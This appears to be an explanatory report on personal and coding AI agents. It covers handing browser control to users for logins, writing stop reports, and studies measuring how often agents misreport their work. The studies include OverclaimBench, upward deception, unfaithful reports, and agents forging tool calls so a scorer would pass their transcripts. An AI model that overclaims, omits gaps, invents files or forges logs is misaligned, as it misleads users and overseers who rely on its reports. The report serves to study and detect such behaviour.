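Many login checks are designed for an account holder who is present. Alcorn lists several that his agent could not complete alone: short-lived codes from an authenticator app, prompts sent to the user's phone, and codes sent to an inbox the agent can't read. His agent had even more trouble with an employer-managed account. The employer blocked the connector, and the agent needed the password and a second factor again each time the session expired.

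These checks call for different kinds of help. A code that expires within a minute may be useless by the time Daniel has sent it in a chat, so he should type it directly into the page. A prompt on his phone needs only a tap, so he doesn't have to take over. The agent can leave the page open, wait and then check whether the login worked.

An agent's remote login can also look like an attack, as when Mahesh Vellanki received a carrier prompt that appeared to come from Iran. Services usually estimate a login's location from its network address. That estimate can be wrong, and a cloud agent may connect from a machine far from the user. A login attempt from an unfamiliar country may therefore be the agent's, but it could also come from an attacker trying the account while the agent is working.

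A user who approves such prompts because "it's probably the agent" may let an attacker in, but refusing them all will block the agent and might lock the account. The agent can help the user decide by announcing each login before it starts, with the service, the time and the location the prompt is likely to show. Some services also display a number on the login page that the user has to match on the phone, and the agent can pass this number on. If the prompt then offers no matching number, the user should reject it.

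Logging in from the user's own computer makes the login less likely to come from an unfamiliar location. According to Kiro's *Browser*, Kiro Crew, an agent from the makers of the coding tool Kiro, works in the user's own Chrome with its existing logins when it can. This brings back the risk that the agent will use the wrong account when several are open, although Kiro limits the agent to tabs it opened itself.

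Alcorn proposes that users approve a login through a separate channel, without giving the agent their codes. The login check is meant to guarantee that a person is present, and he accepts that his proposal would weaken that guarantee. He also wants agents to be able to prove to a website that they have the user's permission, because systems that block bots can't currently tell an authorized agent from an abusive one.

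Checks meant to block bots may also reject the user. Two of the 12 participants in the Magentic-UI study had their answers rejected by CAPTCHAs in the agent's browser. When this happens, the agent should let the user complete the step in an ordinary browser, then check the account for the result.

### What the products record

A takeover can expose a password even if the agent never asks for it. Bytebot logs everything the user does in takeover mode, including key presses, and takes a screenshot of every action so that the agent can learn from it. The company warns users not to enter anything they don't want captured, and provides a separate Desktop tab for logging in, where nothing is recorded. The tab works well for logging in before a task starts, but if a session expires halfway through, the user has to release control before going to the tab, and Bytebot then carries on from the login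 page.

Kiro has its own sign-in form. The user types the password there, and the program enters it on the page without showing it to the agent. The form displays the browser's real address, and if the page moves to another address before the user submits, the program does not fill in the password. This protects against a page that imitates a bank or shop and then redirects.

| Product | How the user steps in | What happens to a typed password | Who can reach the live browser |
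|---|---|---|---|
| Bytebot | Button in the task view; switches on automatically when the agent needs help | Logs key presses and takes screenshots; records nothing in the Desktop tab | Takeover happens in the task view; the documentation describes no link |
| Cloudflare | Link to the live browser | The documentation does not cover recording | Link expires after 5 minutes by default, 1 hour at most |
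| Gemini Agent | "Take control" in the chat | Google's help page does not cover recording during takeover; saves login cookies afterwards | User opens the browser from the Gemini chat |
| ChatGPT cloud browser | Secure form on reaching a sign-in page | Goes to the remote browser; the model does not see it | Form appears in ChatGPT |
| Kiro Crew | Click on the live view, or a sign-in form | Form: used once, never saved. Takeover: keeps only the number of characters typed | Live view streams only to the user's own dashboard |

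These descriptions come from the makers, and none of the documents includes an outside test. Some products may collect more data than a takeover requires. Instinct can capture screen recordings and keyboard input, according to SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch. The article doesn't establish whether Instinct does so while a user enters a password.

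Other people can also see screenshots of what the agent did in the browser if a user shares a Gemini chat, because the public link includes them. Google tells users to check for private information before sharing.

A single way of handling passwords is unlikely to suit everyone. In the Magentic-UI study, two participants wanted the agent to know their passwords, two wanted full control, and one wanted a mixture. This last participant pointed out that family members often forget their passwords and would probably want the agent to fill them in.

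A takeover link needs as much protection as a password, because anyone who can use it may reach the accounts open in the browser. Cloudflare's sample code suggests sending the link by Slack or email, and its page mentions no single-use limit. *My AI Agent Hit a Login Wall* (Nadaf, 2026) describes BrowserAct, a tool that creates similar links. Readers asked in the comments what would happen if a link that gave full control for an hour ended up in the wrong Slack channel, and whether it would stop working if the browser crashed. Nadaf replied that he had not tested this.

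Ideally, the link would work only once, open only after the user has signed in to the agent's own app, and expire as soon as the user hands control back. Keeping the takeover inside the app, as Google and Kiro do, removes the need for a link and helps users recognise fake messages that ask them to "help your agent log in".

### Resuming and re-reading the page

Daniel logs in and gives control back. In Gemini Agent this takes two taps, "End control" and then "Resume", which leaves time to notice a mistake. Kiro also lets the user add a note, such as "I signed in", "Wrong site" or "Stop", and the agent reads it before its next step.

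A note like that is useful, but Daniel may press "Done" after logging in to the wrong account or before the login has finished. The program should discard the action it planned before the takeover and check the current state:

1. Wait for the page to load, then read it again.
2. Compare the account with the one saved at the start.
3. Compare the sailing, the passengers, the car and the price with the request.
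4. Look in the account for a booking that already meets the request.
5. Choose the next action from what is there now.

The second check is easy to leave incomplete. One of Cloudflare's examples waits until GitHub's page contains a username, then reads and prints it, but never compares it with the expected one. The same omission let Bob post from Erik's account.

Daniel might have finished the booking himself, since he was already on the site. Guo and colleagues sorted their 20 participants into four groups by how they intervened. One group stepped in rarely and late, then tended to keep control and often completed the task. The study is too small to show how common this is. But an agent that assumes its user only logged in could book a second crossing, so it has to check the list of bookings first.

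In Daniel's case, the agent finds the right account, with no booking in it. The price has risen to £91, which is still within his limit. The agent shows him the new price, and he approves the payment.

Models still struggle to continue a task after the user changes it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 165 web tasks. About 60% of the way through each run, the user interrupted to add, correct or withdraw a requirement. When the user added one, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 50% of tasks within ten further actions and 55% within thirty. The weakest completed about 23%. Most successes came within the first ten actions. When models failed a task both with and without the interruption, they tended to produce extra text on replanning that didn't help.

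These figures don't measure how much interrupting an agent hurts its performance, because the comparison runs left out the extra requirement instead of including it from the start. The simulated user also only sent messages, whereas in a real takeover the user changes the page too, which gives the agent more to check. Newer models may do better.

Users want to correct an agent without starting again. In early interviews and tests for *Plover* (2026), a tool for steering agents, people struggled to make corrections without losing earlier work. Four Magentic-UI participants asked for a way to change a completed step and rerun the task from there. This is simple for a ferry search, but once the agent has paid, going back a step on the screen does not return the money.

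Even occasional help from a user can make an agent more successful. Mozannar and colleagues ran their agent on 162 research questions with a language model playing the user. When the simulated user had background information on each question, the success rate rose from 30.3% to 51.9%, although the agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks. Part of the rise came from the 18% of tasks in which the agent had no answer and the simulated user gave its own. The experiment tested advice in text, so it is only indirect evidence about takeovers.

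### The stop report

Daniel's agent clicks "Pay", and the page freezes. The agent can't tell whether the payment went through, so it sends Daniel a stop report, a message with the task's status and the decisions the user can make.

A poor version might read:

> Almost there! I've logged in and picked your ferry, but the website is being a bit slow at the payment step. How would you like to proceed?

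Daniel can't tell from this whether he has paid or has a place on the ferry. The obvious answer is "try again", but that may cost him the most. He also doesn't know what the agent will do if he doesn't reply.

A useful report covers the following:

- the goal, including any limits the user set
- what the agent has done and confirmed
- what is uncertain
- which account it used
- why it stopped
- two or three options, each with its consequences
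- what will happen if the user doesn't answer

For the same booking:

> Your ferry is not confirmed, and your £91 payment may have gone through. I need you to choose option A, B or C. You asked for the 10:15 ferry on Saturday 17 October for two adults and a car, for up to £100. You are logged in to your personal ferry account, and I clicked "Pay" once, at 18:42, using the card ending 4417. At 18:50 your account showed no booking, and I don't know whether the company received the payment. I stopped because paying again could charge you twice. In option A, I check your account again at 19:15. This costs nothing, but if the payment failed, the ferry may sell out in the meantime. In option B, you phone the ferry company and ask whether it has your payment, which may be quicker. In option C, I pay again now, which could secure a place, but you might pay £182 in total. If you don't answer, I will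 do A and tell you the result. I will not pay again without your approval.

The first line contains the decision, because a phone notification may show only that line. The program can fill in the account and the times from its own log, which is safer than having the model generate them. The model still has to describe what is uncertain, and may do so badly.

This design is a proposal, and none of the user studies above compared different stop reports. However, three people in the Magentic-UI study found the agent's text too wordy, and one participant in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* wanted the agent to highlight the important terms instead of showing "a long article". For a simpler stall, two sentences may be enough. If Daniel had only needed to log in, the agent could have told him that it had filled in the form, had not paid, and would lose the place at 18:20.

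If Daniel doesn't answer a message, the agent should default to a step he can accept even if he never sees the message. For example, it could check the account again but should not pay again. Waiting can also do harm if the last place sells, so the agent's report has to mention that risk.

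## How often agents overstate what they did

Daniel's agent told him it could not confirm his payment. Another agent might look at the same frozen page and write "your ferry is booked". Complaints cover only the false reports that users catch, so researchers also compare agents' reports with the log of their actions, or with the state of the service or files afterwards.

### Four faults in one booking report

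Suppose Nadia asks her agent to compare the cancellation terms of four hotels in Porto and book the cheapest one that allows free cancellation. Its report could go wrong in four ways:

| Fault | What the agent reports | What happened | What exposes the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overclaim | "I read the terms of all four hotels." | It opened the terms of only two | The agent's own record |
| False success | "Your room is booked." | The hotel has no booking for her | The hotel's booking system |
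| Omission | "I booked the Aurora, which allows free cancellation." | This is true, but the agent does not mention the two hotels it never checked | The agent's record, compared with her request |
| Ordinary factual error | "The Aurora is five minutes from the station." | The walk takes 25 minutes | A map |

These faults can occur separately. "All four" is an overclaim even if the Aurora is the cheapest. If the agent saw a confirmation page and the hotel's system then lost the booking, "your room is booked" is a false success, but the agent did everything it reported. A single sentence can also combine both faults, as "I checked your account and the booking is there" does if the agent never opened the account and the booking does not exist.

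None of these labels requires proof of intent. Calling a statement a lie would require showing that the agent believed it was false and meant to mislead Nadia, which no one can establish from a log of clicks. The model may have written "all four" only because such reports usually end that way. Nadia can still check the statement against the record, and she has the same reason to distrust it regardless of why the model wrote it.

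### How OverclaimBench works

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether coding agents accurately report how much of a job they did. Their test suite, OverclaimBench, gives an agent a folder of files to review and asks for a short brief that includes the scope of the review. It has five scenarios:

| Scenario | Files that count | Planted defects |
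|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4, such as stored full card numbers |
| Review of a cloud infrastructure set-up | 100 | 1, a fraud alarm with its response switched off |
| Decision on whether to release a payments service | 221 | 4, such as a missing permission check |
| Check of a collection of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 incorrect proof steps |
| Plan for a software team's next work period | 519 | 3, such as a backup that fails silently |

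Nothing blocks the agent from finishing. The largest set of files fills 76% of the smallest context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) among the eight proprietary models. The prompts don't pressure the agent or encourage it to hide anything.

The measurement has three steps:

1. A program records every tool call the agent makes and everything the tools return.
2. For each file, the program looks for lines that appear in no other file. If at least one such line reached the agent or one of its subagents (helper agents that it starts), the file counts as touched.
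3. If any file remains untouched, a separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, compares the agent's final message and saved report with the list of untouched files. It labels the run an admission, an omission or an explicit overclaim.

Smyth and colleagues ran eight proprietary models in their makers' own command-line tools and four open-weight models in Claude Code, for a total of 1,140 runs. Eleven models completed 20 runs of each scenario. Gemini 3.1 Pro contributed only 40 runs because it refused the three scenarios that involved code.

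### Where the 80.4% comes from

Agents touched every file in 366 runs and left at least one unread in the other 774, or 67.9%. Of those 774 incomplete runs, 152 admitted the gap, 213 left it out and 409 explicitly claimed a complete review. Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups misleading:

(213 + 409) / 774 = 622 / 774 = 80.4%

Agents gave misleading reports in 622 of all 1,140 runs (54.6%). If only explicit false claims count, the rate is 409 of the 774 incomplete runs (52.8%).

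Some overclaims were extreme. In one proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs but reported reading all of them in full. Omissions tend to be subtler. One GPT-5.6-terra run accurately reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" but didn't mention that it had left 85 of them unopened. Agents can also be clear about how much they checked. Claude Opus 5 once gave the number of proofs it had read line by line and described the 113 unread proofs in one folder as the main gap in its review.

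| Model | Incomplete runs | Explicit overclaims | Omissions | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 44 | 31 | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 34 | 22 | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 28 | 46 | 90.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 42 | 15 | 85.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 22 | 12 | 85.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 48 | 14 | 82.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 42 | 5 | 82.5% |
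| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 75.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 75.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 35 | 5 | 66.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 31 | 8 | 65.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 59.0% |

The ranking of models depends on whether omissions count as overstatement. Grok-4.6 explicitly overclaimed in fewer than 10% of its incomplete runs, the lowest rate of any model, but it usually didn't mention that it had left material unread. Whenever Opus 5 failed to admit this, it claimed to have read everything.

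### Delegation and missed defects

An agent can cover more files by dividing them among subagents. Smyth and colleagues tested this with six Claude and GPT models in 1,200 further runs, requiring subagents in half and prohibiting them in the rest. With subagents, the average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195.

Among the reviews that remained incomplete, however, the misleading share rose from 80.7% without subagents to 93.8% with them. The increase came from the Claude models, since the GPT models were already above 90%. Users still received fewer misleading reports overall when agents delegated. Multiplying the shares by the numbers of incomplete reviews gives 276 misleading reports out of 600 without subagents and 183 out of 600 with them. The two groups of incomplete reviews may also differ, because agents with subagents could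 have completed the reviews they would otherwise have honestly reported as incomplete.

A false claim can hide missed defects. In runs where agents explicitly overclaimed, they missed 58.2% of the planted defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4% they missed in runs where they touched every file. They missed 42.0% in runs with omissions and the most, 76.8%, in runs where they admitted their gaps.

Overclaiming itself therefore probably doesn't make an agent miss defects. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they hadn't, so unread material explains most of the misses. But a false claim of a complete review gives users a reason to stop checking, when an admission that the review was incomplete would have warned them to look further.

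### Lenient coverage and a model as judge

The coverage measure is lenient because it counts a file as covered once the agent has read a single line of it. Only 19.3% of runs read every unique line. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. In one proof review, GPT-5.6-sol touched all 240 files and reported reading them all, but had read only 57% of the lines. OverclaimBench counts this run as complete, so the true number of overclaims is probably higher than 409.

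However, the measure treats all gaps alike. A run that misses one document out of 519 counts as incomplete, just like one that misses 413. A reviewer can also reasonably search for risky code instead of opening every file, but the agent had been asked to describe its scope and could have mentioned this choice.

Using a model as judge introduces another source of error. Smyth and colleagues had Opus 4.8 judge each incomplete run eight more times, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases. Most disagreements were about whether a report was an overclaim or an omission, which does not affect the 80.4% figure. This level of agreement shows that the judge is consistent, but it could still be repeating the same mistakes. The paper reports no comparison with human verdicts, and the judge comes from the same company as three of the tested models.

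The rates also apply only to demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues made the folders large and spread the evidence across files, partly because simpler folders did not reliably produce overclaims. They refined the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison against that model.

Developers also test their own models for overstatement. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, which covers the model's pre-release tests, scores "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding. Such scores are comparable with OverclaimBench only if the tasks and definitions match. More recently, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 more often goes along with system prompts (a deployer's standing instructions to the model) that ask it to assert things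 it knows to be false. This finding concerns a different kind of honesty from OverclaimBench, whose agents had no such instructions.

### False reports in real coding work

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 real sessions that developers had made public. They used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had reported its own work inaccurately. Because the figure covers only these episodes, it doesn't measure how common inaccurate reports are across all sessions or all reports, and it omits false reports that the developer believed or silently fixed.

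The share of such episodes rose between February 2025 and April 2026, but this doesn't show that agents became less honest. Objections of all kinds became rarer relative to the number of user messages. When Tang and colleagues analysed code editors and command-line tools separately, neither showed a significant rise. Command-line sessions have a higher share of false reports and became more common, which may explain some of the overall increase.

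In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) drew a random sample from one of the same collections of sessions to find false reports that nobody had challenged. One researcher compared 435 reports with the agents' records, and another verified the labels. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57. Each report contained about six checkable claims, so a report with one false claim could still be mostly accurate.

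"Unfaithful" is a broader label than "overclaim". It covers any claim about the work that the records contradict or do not support, including a wrong explanation of a bug. Yang and colleagues sorted 339 such claims from a separate set of cases, in which a user had challenged the agent and the agent had admitted the problem:

| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | "All changes are in place", although some controls on the page are unchanged |
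| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | A to-do list has grown to 14 items, when it has 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | A possible cause of missing sound presented as the established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | A test result for an old version credited to a new one |

Some claims belong to more than one category. The proportions may differ among false reports that nobody noticed, because all these cases began with a user's objection.

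Many of these agents did real work but reported achieving more than they had. In one case, the task was to update a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into a software project. The agent combined the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to the main project, and the pull request was tracking the contributor's copy, so the pull request had not changed. The user discovered this because the page still showed conflicts.

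Another agent uploaded a fix for a live service and reported it "deployed and healthy". The health check did run, but it tested the previous version, and the new one had not started. A third agent said a fix was "already on that PR", but the pull request had merged more than an hour before the fix existed. A personal agent could make the same kind of mistake by treating "message sent" as proof that the right person received it.

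After a challenge, resolving one of these mistakes took a median of three user turns and 5.57 minutes of recorded response and execution time. The averages were higher, at 4.3 turns and 12.71 minutes, because a few cases took much longer.

### When the agent hits an obstacle

OverclaimBench gives agents tasks they can finish. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied what agents report when they can't finish a task. They tested 11 models on 200 tasks with a broken tool, an unsuitable file or a document that did not exist.

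Guo and colleagues call the failure "upward deception", by analogy with employees who hide bad news from a manager. In their definition, *g* is the user's goal, *R* the final report, *τ* the record of what the agent did, and Φ a function that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The label applies when

Φ(*R*, *g*) > Φ(*τ*, *g*)

The agent reports success on a task that failed according to the record. Despite the word "deception", the formula does not include the agent's beliefs or motives.

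| Obstacle | What counted against the agent | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file is broken | Does not report the failure | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file lacks the needed information | Does not report the gap | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | Uses the other file without telling the user | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| The agent has no download tool | Does not report the failed download | 72.0% | 30–97.5% |
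| The requested document does not exist | Does not report that it is missing | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

Some agents wrote the missing document themselves and saved it under the requested name. On average, they passed off such a file as real in 22.3% of the tasks without a download tool and 45.0% of those with a non-existent document. Guo and colleagues counted an agent as honest if the file or the message contained any hint that the content was invented.

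Some of this behaviour came from following the user's instructions too literally. Many tasks required a fixed format, such as one letter from a multiple-choice list, which left no obvious place to report a broken tool. When the researchers removed the format requirement for three models, the share of unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5%, from 95% to 72.5% and from 87.5% to 52.5%. Telling the same models to report problems instead of guessing also helped, but 25% to 50% of failures still went unreported. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current rates may differ.

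### Tests closer to personal agents

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) checked agents' claims against the final state of simulated services. One set of tests, tau2-bench, has agents handle customer requests for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. An airline agent might tell a customer that it has changed a reservation and refunded $686 when the database shows neither.

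Across eight model families, agents falsely claimed success in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed shop runs. Most runs succeeded, so these false claims occurred in roughly one in ten of all airline and shop runs. The share of failures with a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Advani identified the claims by searching for phrases such as "has been" and "successfully". People who checked a sample of 200 labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

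In the telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of the service independently, only 3% of failures were false successes. Such checks may discourage false claims, but with a single domain and only 15 cases, other differences between the tasks could explain the result.

The other set, AppWorld, is the closest match to a personal agent's work. Its tasks involve simulated email, calendar, payment, music and shopping apps, and the agent records "success" or "fail" at the end. Agents recorded success in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs that had a verdict. The models are much older than those in current products, with GPT-4o among the newest. Advani also left out runs without a verdict and two agent designs that always recorded success when they finished. Because the 75.8% covers only some failed runs by old models, it does not measure how often a personal agent makes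 a false claim.

AppWorld agents call the apps through code, while many personal agents click through web pages. Advani leaves open whether the results extend to web navigation. Lee and Choi's two small models also falsely reported completing desktop tasks, which is some evidence that the problem occurs in agents that operate a screen.

As with users' complaints, personal agents probably make the same kinds of false report as coding agents, but not at the same rates. Few consumers ask an agent to review 519 documents, and a booking has fewer steps to skip. But a traveller may not discover a missing booking until they reach the hotel, whereas a programmer can run the code within minutes. Personal agents could therefore make fewer false claims than coding agents, but more of those claims could go unnoticed.

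### Why agents overstate their work

One proposed cause is training that rewards apparent success. Developers score models on training tasks, and if a grader can't tell a true "done" from a false one, it rewards both, and the model learns to produce convincing reports. Smyth and colleagues also suggest that the problem can arise even when the grader makes no mistakes. If the training tasks are so easy that the model always does what it reports, the same scores reward both doing the work and claiming to have done it, and the difference appears only later, on longer jobs.

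OverclaimBench didn't test either explanation, and the most direct evidence comes from a developer. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by an earlier model, o3, to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then rewarded models for admitting failure on impossible tasks. Guo and colleagues' results for GPT-5 suggest that such training works unevenly. The model always reported missing documents but failed to report a broken reading tool in 62.5% of cases. The later GPT-5.6 models were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete runs on OverclaimBench. This pattern supports the idea that training shapes reports, but it doesn't prove that rewards caused the original problem.

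Lost context is a weaker explanation for these results. An agent whose earlier steps have been replaced by a summary could report a plan as completed work. Tang and colleagues attributed only 4.30% of the episodes they studied to context loss, but they could not identify a cause for about half of the false reports, so the real share may be higher. In OverclaimBench, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. Forgetting can't explain why an agent reports reading 239 proofs that it never opened. Lost context may matter more for a personal agent that works on a task for weeks.

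Agents can also pass on false claims from their subagents. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which says the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Incomplete reviews were misleading more often when agents delegated, which fits this explanation. But when Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 could choose whether to delegate, they explicitly overclaimed in 55.8% of incomplete reviews with subagents and 74.1% of those without. This comparison shows that agents often overclaim even without subagents, but not that delegation helps, because the agents may have delegated different kinds of task.

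The records most clearly show agents claiming results they had only inferred from an intermediate step. Yang and colleagues found 56 such claims. In one case, an agent tested a software plug-in with a simulated version of the program it belonged to. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plug-in would start without hanging. The plug-in hung when the user tried it with the real program.

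A model can also infer a document's contents from what similar documents usually contain. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof, in some runs it restated the faulty step in its correct form and then certified that it had checked every line. In Advani's tests, Qwen3-Max-Thinking wrote long explanations of why an action should have worked, then reported success without checking.

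Guo and colleagues suggest that weak error signals make this easier. A failed download may appear in the record as one short line among hundreds, and nothing forces the model to act on it. Nadia's agent may receive even less information, because a failed booking can leave a page with no error message.

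## Checking an agent's report, and training agents to report honestly

Even when an agent receives no error message, it can check for the result it was meant to produce. If it reports "I cancelled it", the program running it can turn that claim into a postcondition, a fact that must be true if the task was done, and query the service to check whether it is true.

### Turning "I cancelled it" into a postcondition

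Suppose Helen's agent ends her photo-editing job with the report "I cancelled it." The sentence leaves out which plan, in which account and from what date. A usable postcondition is that the account under Helen's personal address shows the individual plan as cancelled, with no further payment due. The program can check it like this:

1. Write the postcondition down before the agent starts, so that the agent can't pick an easier one afterwards.
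2. Read the plan's status before the agent changes anything. If Helen had already cancelled the plan in March, the postcondition would hold, but the agent's report would still be false.
3. When the agent finishes, load the account page afresh. Some pages display a change as soon as someone clicks, before the server has accepted it.
4. Confirm that the page belongs to the right account, then read the plan's status.
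5. Check that nothing else changed. The plan that Helen's colleagues use should still be active.

If the page won't load or the status is unclear, the program has to record "unknown", which must not count as a pass. *Bounded Loops* (2026) presents a tool for verifying agents' logs that applies this rule strictly. The tool signals a problem both when a check fails and when it can't carry out the check.

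### Which evidence to trust

A program can't always read the result from the service, so it may have to rely on weaker evidence. For a claim about a result, such as a booking or a cancellation, a sensible order from strongest to weakest is:

| Evidence | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The service's own record, freshly loaded | The current state of the booking, plan or payment | It may belong to another account, lag behind a recent change, or show a request that the service later rejects |
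| A confirmation number | The service received a request and gave it a reference | It may belong to an earlier order or only acknowledge receipt, and a model can invent one |
| The tool log | What the program sent and what came back | A "success" reply may mean only that the request arrived, and entries may be missing or forged |
| A screenshot | What the page displayed at one moment | It may cut off the account name or show a change that the server never saved |
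| The agent's statement | What the model wrote | The model may have written it without any of the evidence above |

A confirmation number becomes much better evidence once the program looks it up in the user's account. The ranking of evidence also depends on the claim. A hotel's booking system has no record of whether Nadia's agent read the cancellation terms, so the tool log is the best evidence of that.

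Even an accurate log can mislead if the agent keeps only part of it. In a case from Yang and colleagues, a coding agent ran a program that looks for errors in code and kept only the output lines containing "Checked". The one remaining line showed that the program had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The program can print that line even when it has found errors, but the agent reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error.

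A log can also lose its last entries without looking damaged. In some logs, each entry stores a digest, a short fingerprint calculated from the entry before it. Editing an old entry then causes a mismatch, but removing entries from the end leaves the remaining digests consistent. The tool in *Bounded Loops* therefore checks separately whether the entries fit together, whether the latest digest matches a copy kept elsewhere, and whether the log covers every attempt.

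Agents have also forged log entries. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, the testing organisation METR examined roughly 1,300 transcripts. According to Smyth and colleagues, at least 96 contained clear evidence of fake tool calls, and the agents had expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts. The program should therefore write the log itself, where the agent can't edit it.

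### Checking each claim against the log

A report can mix true and false claims, so a single verdict on the whole report is not very useful. Claim-by-claim checking works as follows:

1. Split the report into statements that the log could support or contradict.
2. Find the log entries that bear on each statement.
3. Check that the entries concern the same item, account and time as the statement.
4. Mark the statement as supported, contradicted or unresolved, and keep a link to the entries.

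The third step catches real evidence that doesn't support the agent's claim. If an agent tries to move a hotel booking from Friday to Saturday and fails, the Friday confirmation is still in the log. A checker that looks only for a confirmation from the right hotel will accept it as proof of the change.

Yang and colleagues built a checker of this kind, FaithDetector, on OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. It takes a coding agent's report and the records from before the report, then judges each claim and gives evidence for its judgment. They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 reports. Of the claims it flagged, 90.9% were unfaithful (its precision), and it found 87.0% of all the unfaithful claims (its recall). When the team gave the same model the same records and only asked whether the report contained any unfaithful claims, precision was 78.8% and recall was 59.7%. The comparison doesn't show which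 part of FaithDetector's procedure caused the improvement.

Some of FaithDetector's false alarms came from requiring too much proof. In one case, an agent reported that an installation command had created a file. The file hadn't existed beforehand, the command had succeeded, and that command normally creates the file. FaithDetector still flagged the report because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards. The test also left out claims that the researchers couldn't settle from the records, and those claims are probably the hardest to check.

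An agent's report is easier to check if the agent claims only what its evidence establishes. For example, "The shop accepted my return request, and I have not yet seen the refund" keeps the useful part of "your refund is sorted" without implying that the money has arrived. Yang and colleagues propose this style for coding reports but have not tested how it affects readers' decisions.

Checking the claims in a report can't reveal an omission, such as the two hotels that Nadia's agent skipped. To catch it, the program needs a list of all four hotels from before the search began. In *ClaimReceipt*, Zhu and Chang (2026) apply the same idea to tests of AI agents. They committed to a list of 30 assignments before running any of them, and each run had to produce a signed receipt. When they withheld one receipt, the verifier reported that it couldn't confirm full coverage. Without the list, the 29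 valid receipts would have looked like a complete set.

### Why a second model can repeat the first one's mistake

Many developers have a second model read an agent's record and judge whether the task succeeded. This helps only if the second model makes different mistakes from the agent. If both treat the message "your refund has been processed" as a sign of success, the second model will approve the agent's report even when no refund was made.

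Advani found this problem when five models acting as judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, tried to distinguish false successes from real ones in the customer-service tasks. Advani scored them by AUROC, the chance that a judge finds a random false success more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5, and no judge exceeded 0.65 with any of the prompts, even when it received the full task specification. Advani examined three of the judges for the cause, and all three rated runs with confident closing language as more complete, regardless of the actual outcome.

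Removing the agent's closing message raised Sonnet 4.5's score as a judge from 0.576 to 0.640, but the rest of the record still misled it. In the AppWorld tests, where agents wrote no closing message, judges treated long sequences of actions as a sign of success. Reminding Sonnet 4.5 that reading data can't complete a task that requires a change made its judgments worse.

Advani trained a much simpler detector on the words in past runs, without a language model, and it did better than the best model judge. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it found 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the judge at the same flag rate. Half of the detector's alarms were wrong. When it flagged 5% of runs, 72% of its alarms were correct, but it found only 51% of the false successes. Flagging 20% of runs raised the share found to 89%, but only 31% of the alarms were correct.

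The detector learns the vocabulary of a particular service. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on shop tasks, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.69. Rewriting honest failure messages in a confident style also changed its classification in roughly 20% to 25% of cases. It is useful for deciding which reports to check further, but it can't establish what happened.

In the AppWorld results, when an agent falsely claimed success, it had often made many requests to read data and none to change it. This suggests that any personal agent's program could enforce a rule to reject a report of a change if the agent made no request to change data. For example, an agent that reports a cancellation after only opening pages has almost certainly not cancelled anything.

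### A checker that looks up the evidence

A checker that must support each verdict with evidence from the original source can avoid relying on the agent's wording. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system, called Sauron. It resembles a claim-to-evidence ledger, a list that links each claim to the record behind it.

In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to track February's spending and update a report on savings for a house. The agent replies that the report is updated. Sauron checks the work against a list of requirements:

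1. One model searches the log and the saved files for evidence. It finds an Amazon total of $1,147 in the report and $1,832.48 in the account data that the agent had retrieved.
2. It submits each finding with the exact location of the source.
3. A separate verifier goes back to that location. Ordinary code compares exact values, while a model that sees only the finding and the cited passage judges anything open to interpretation.
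4. The verifier rejects findings whose source it can't retrieve.
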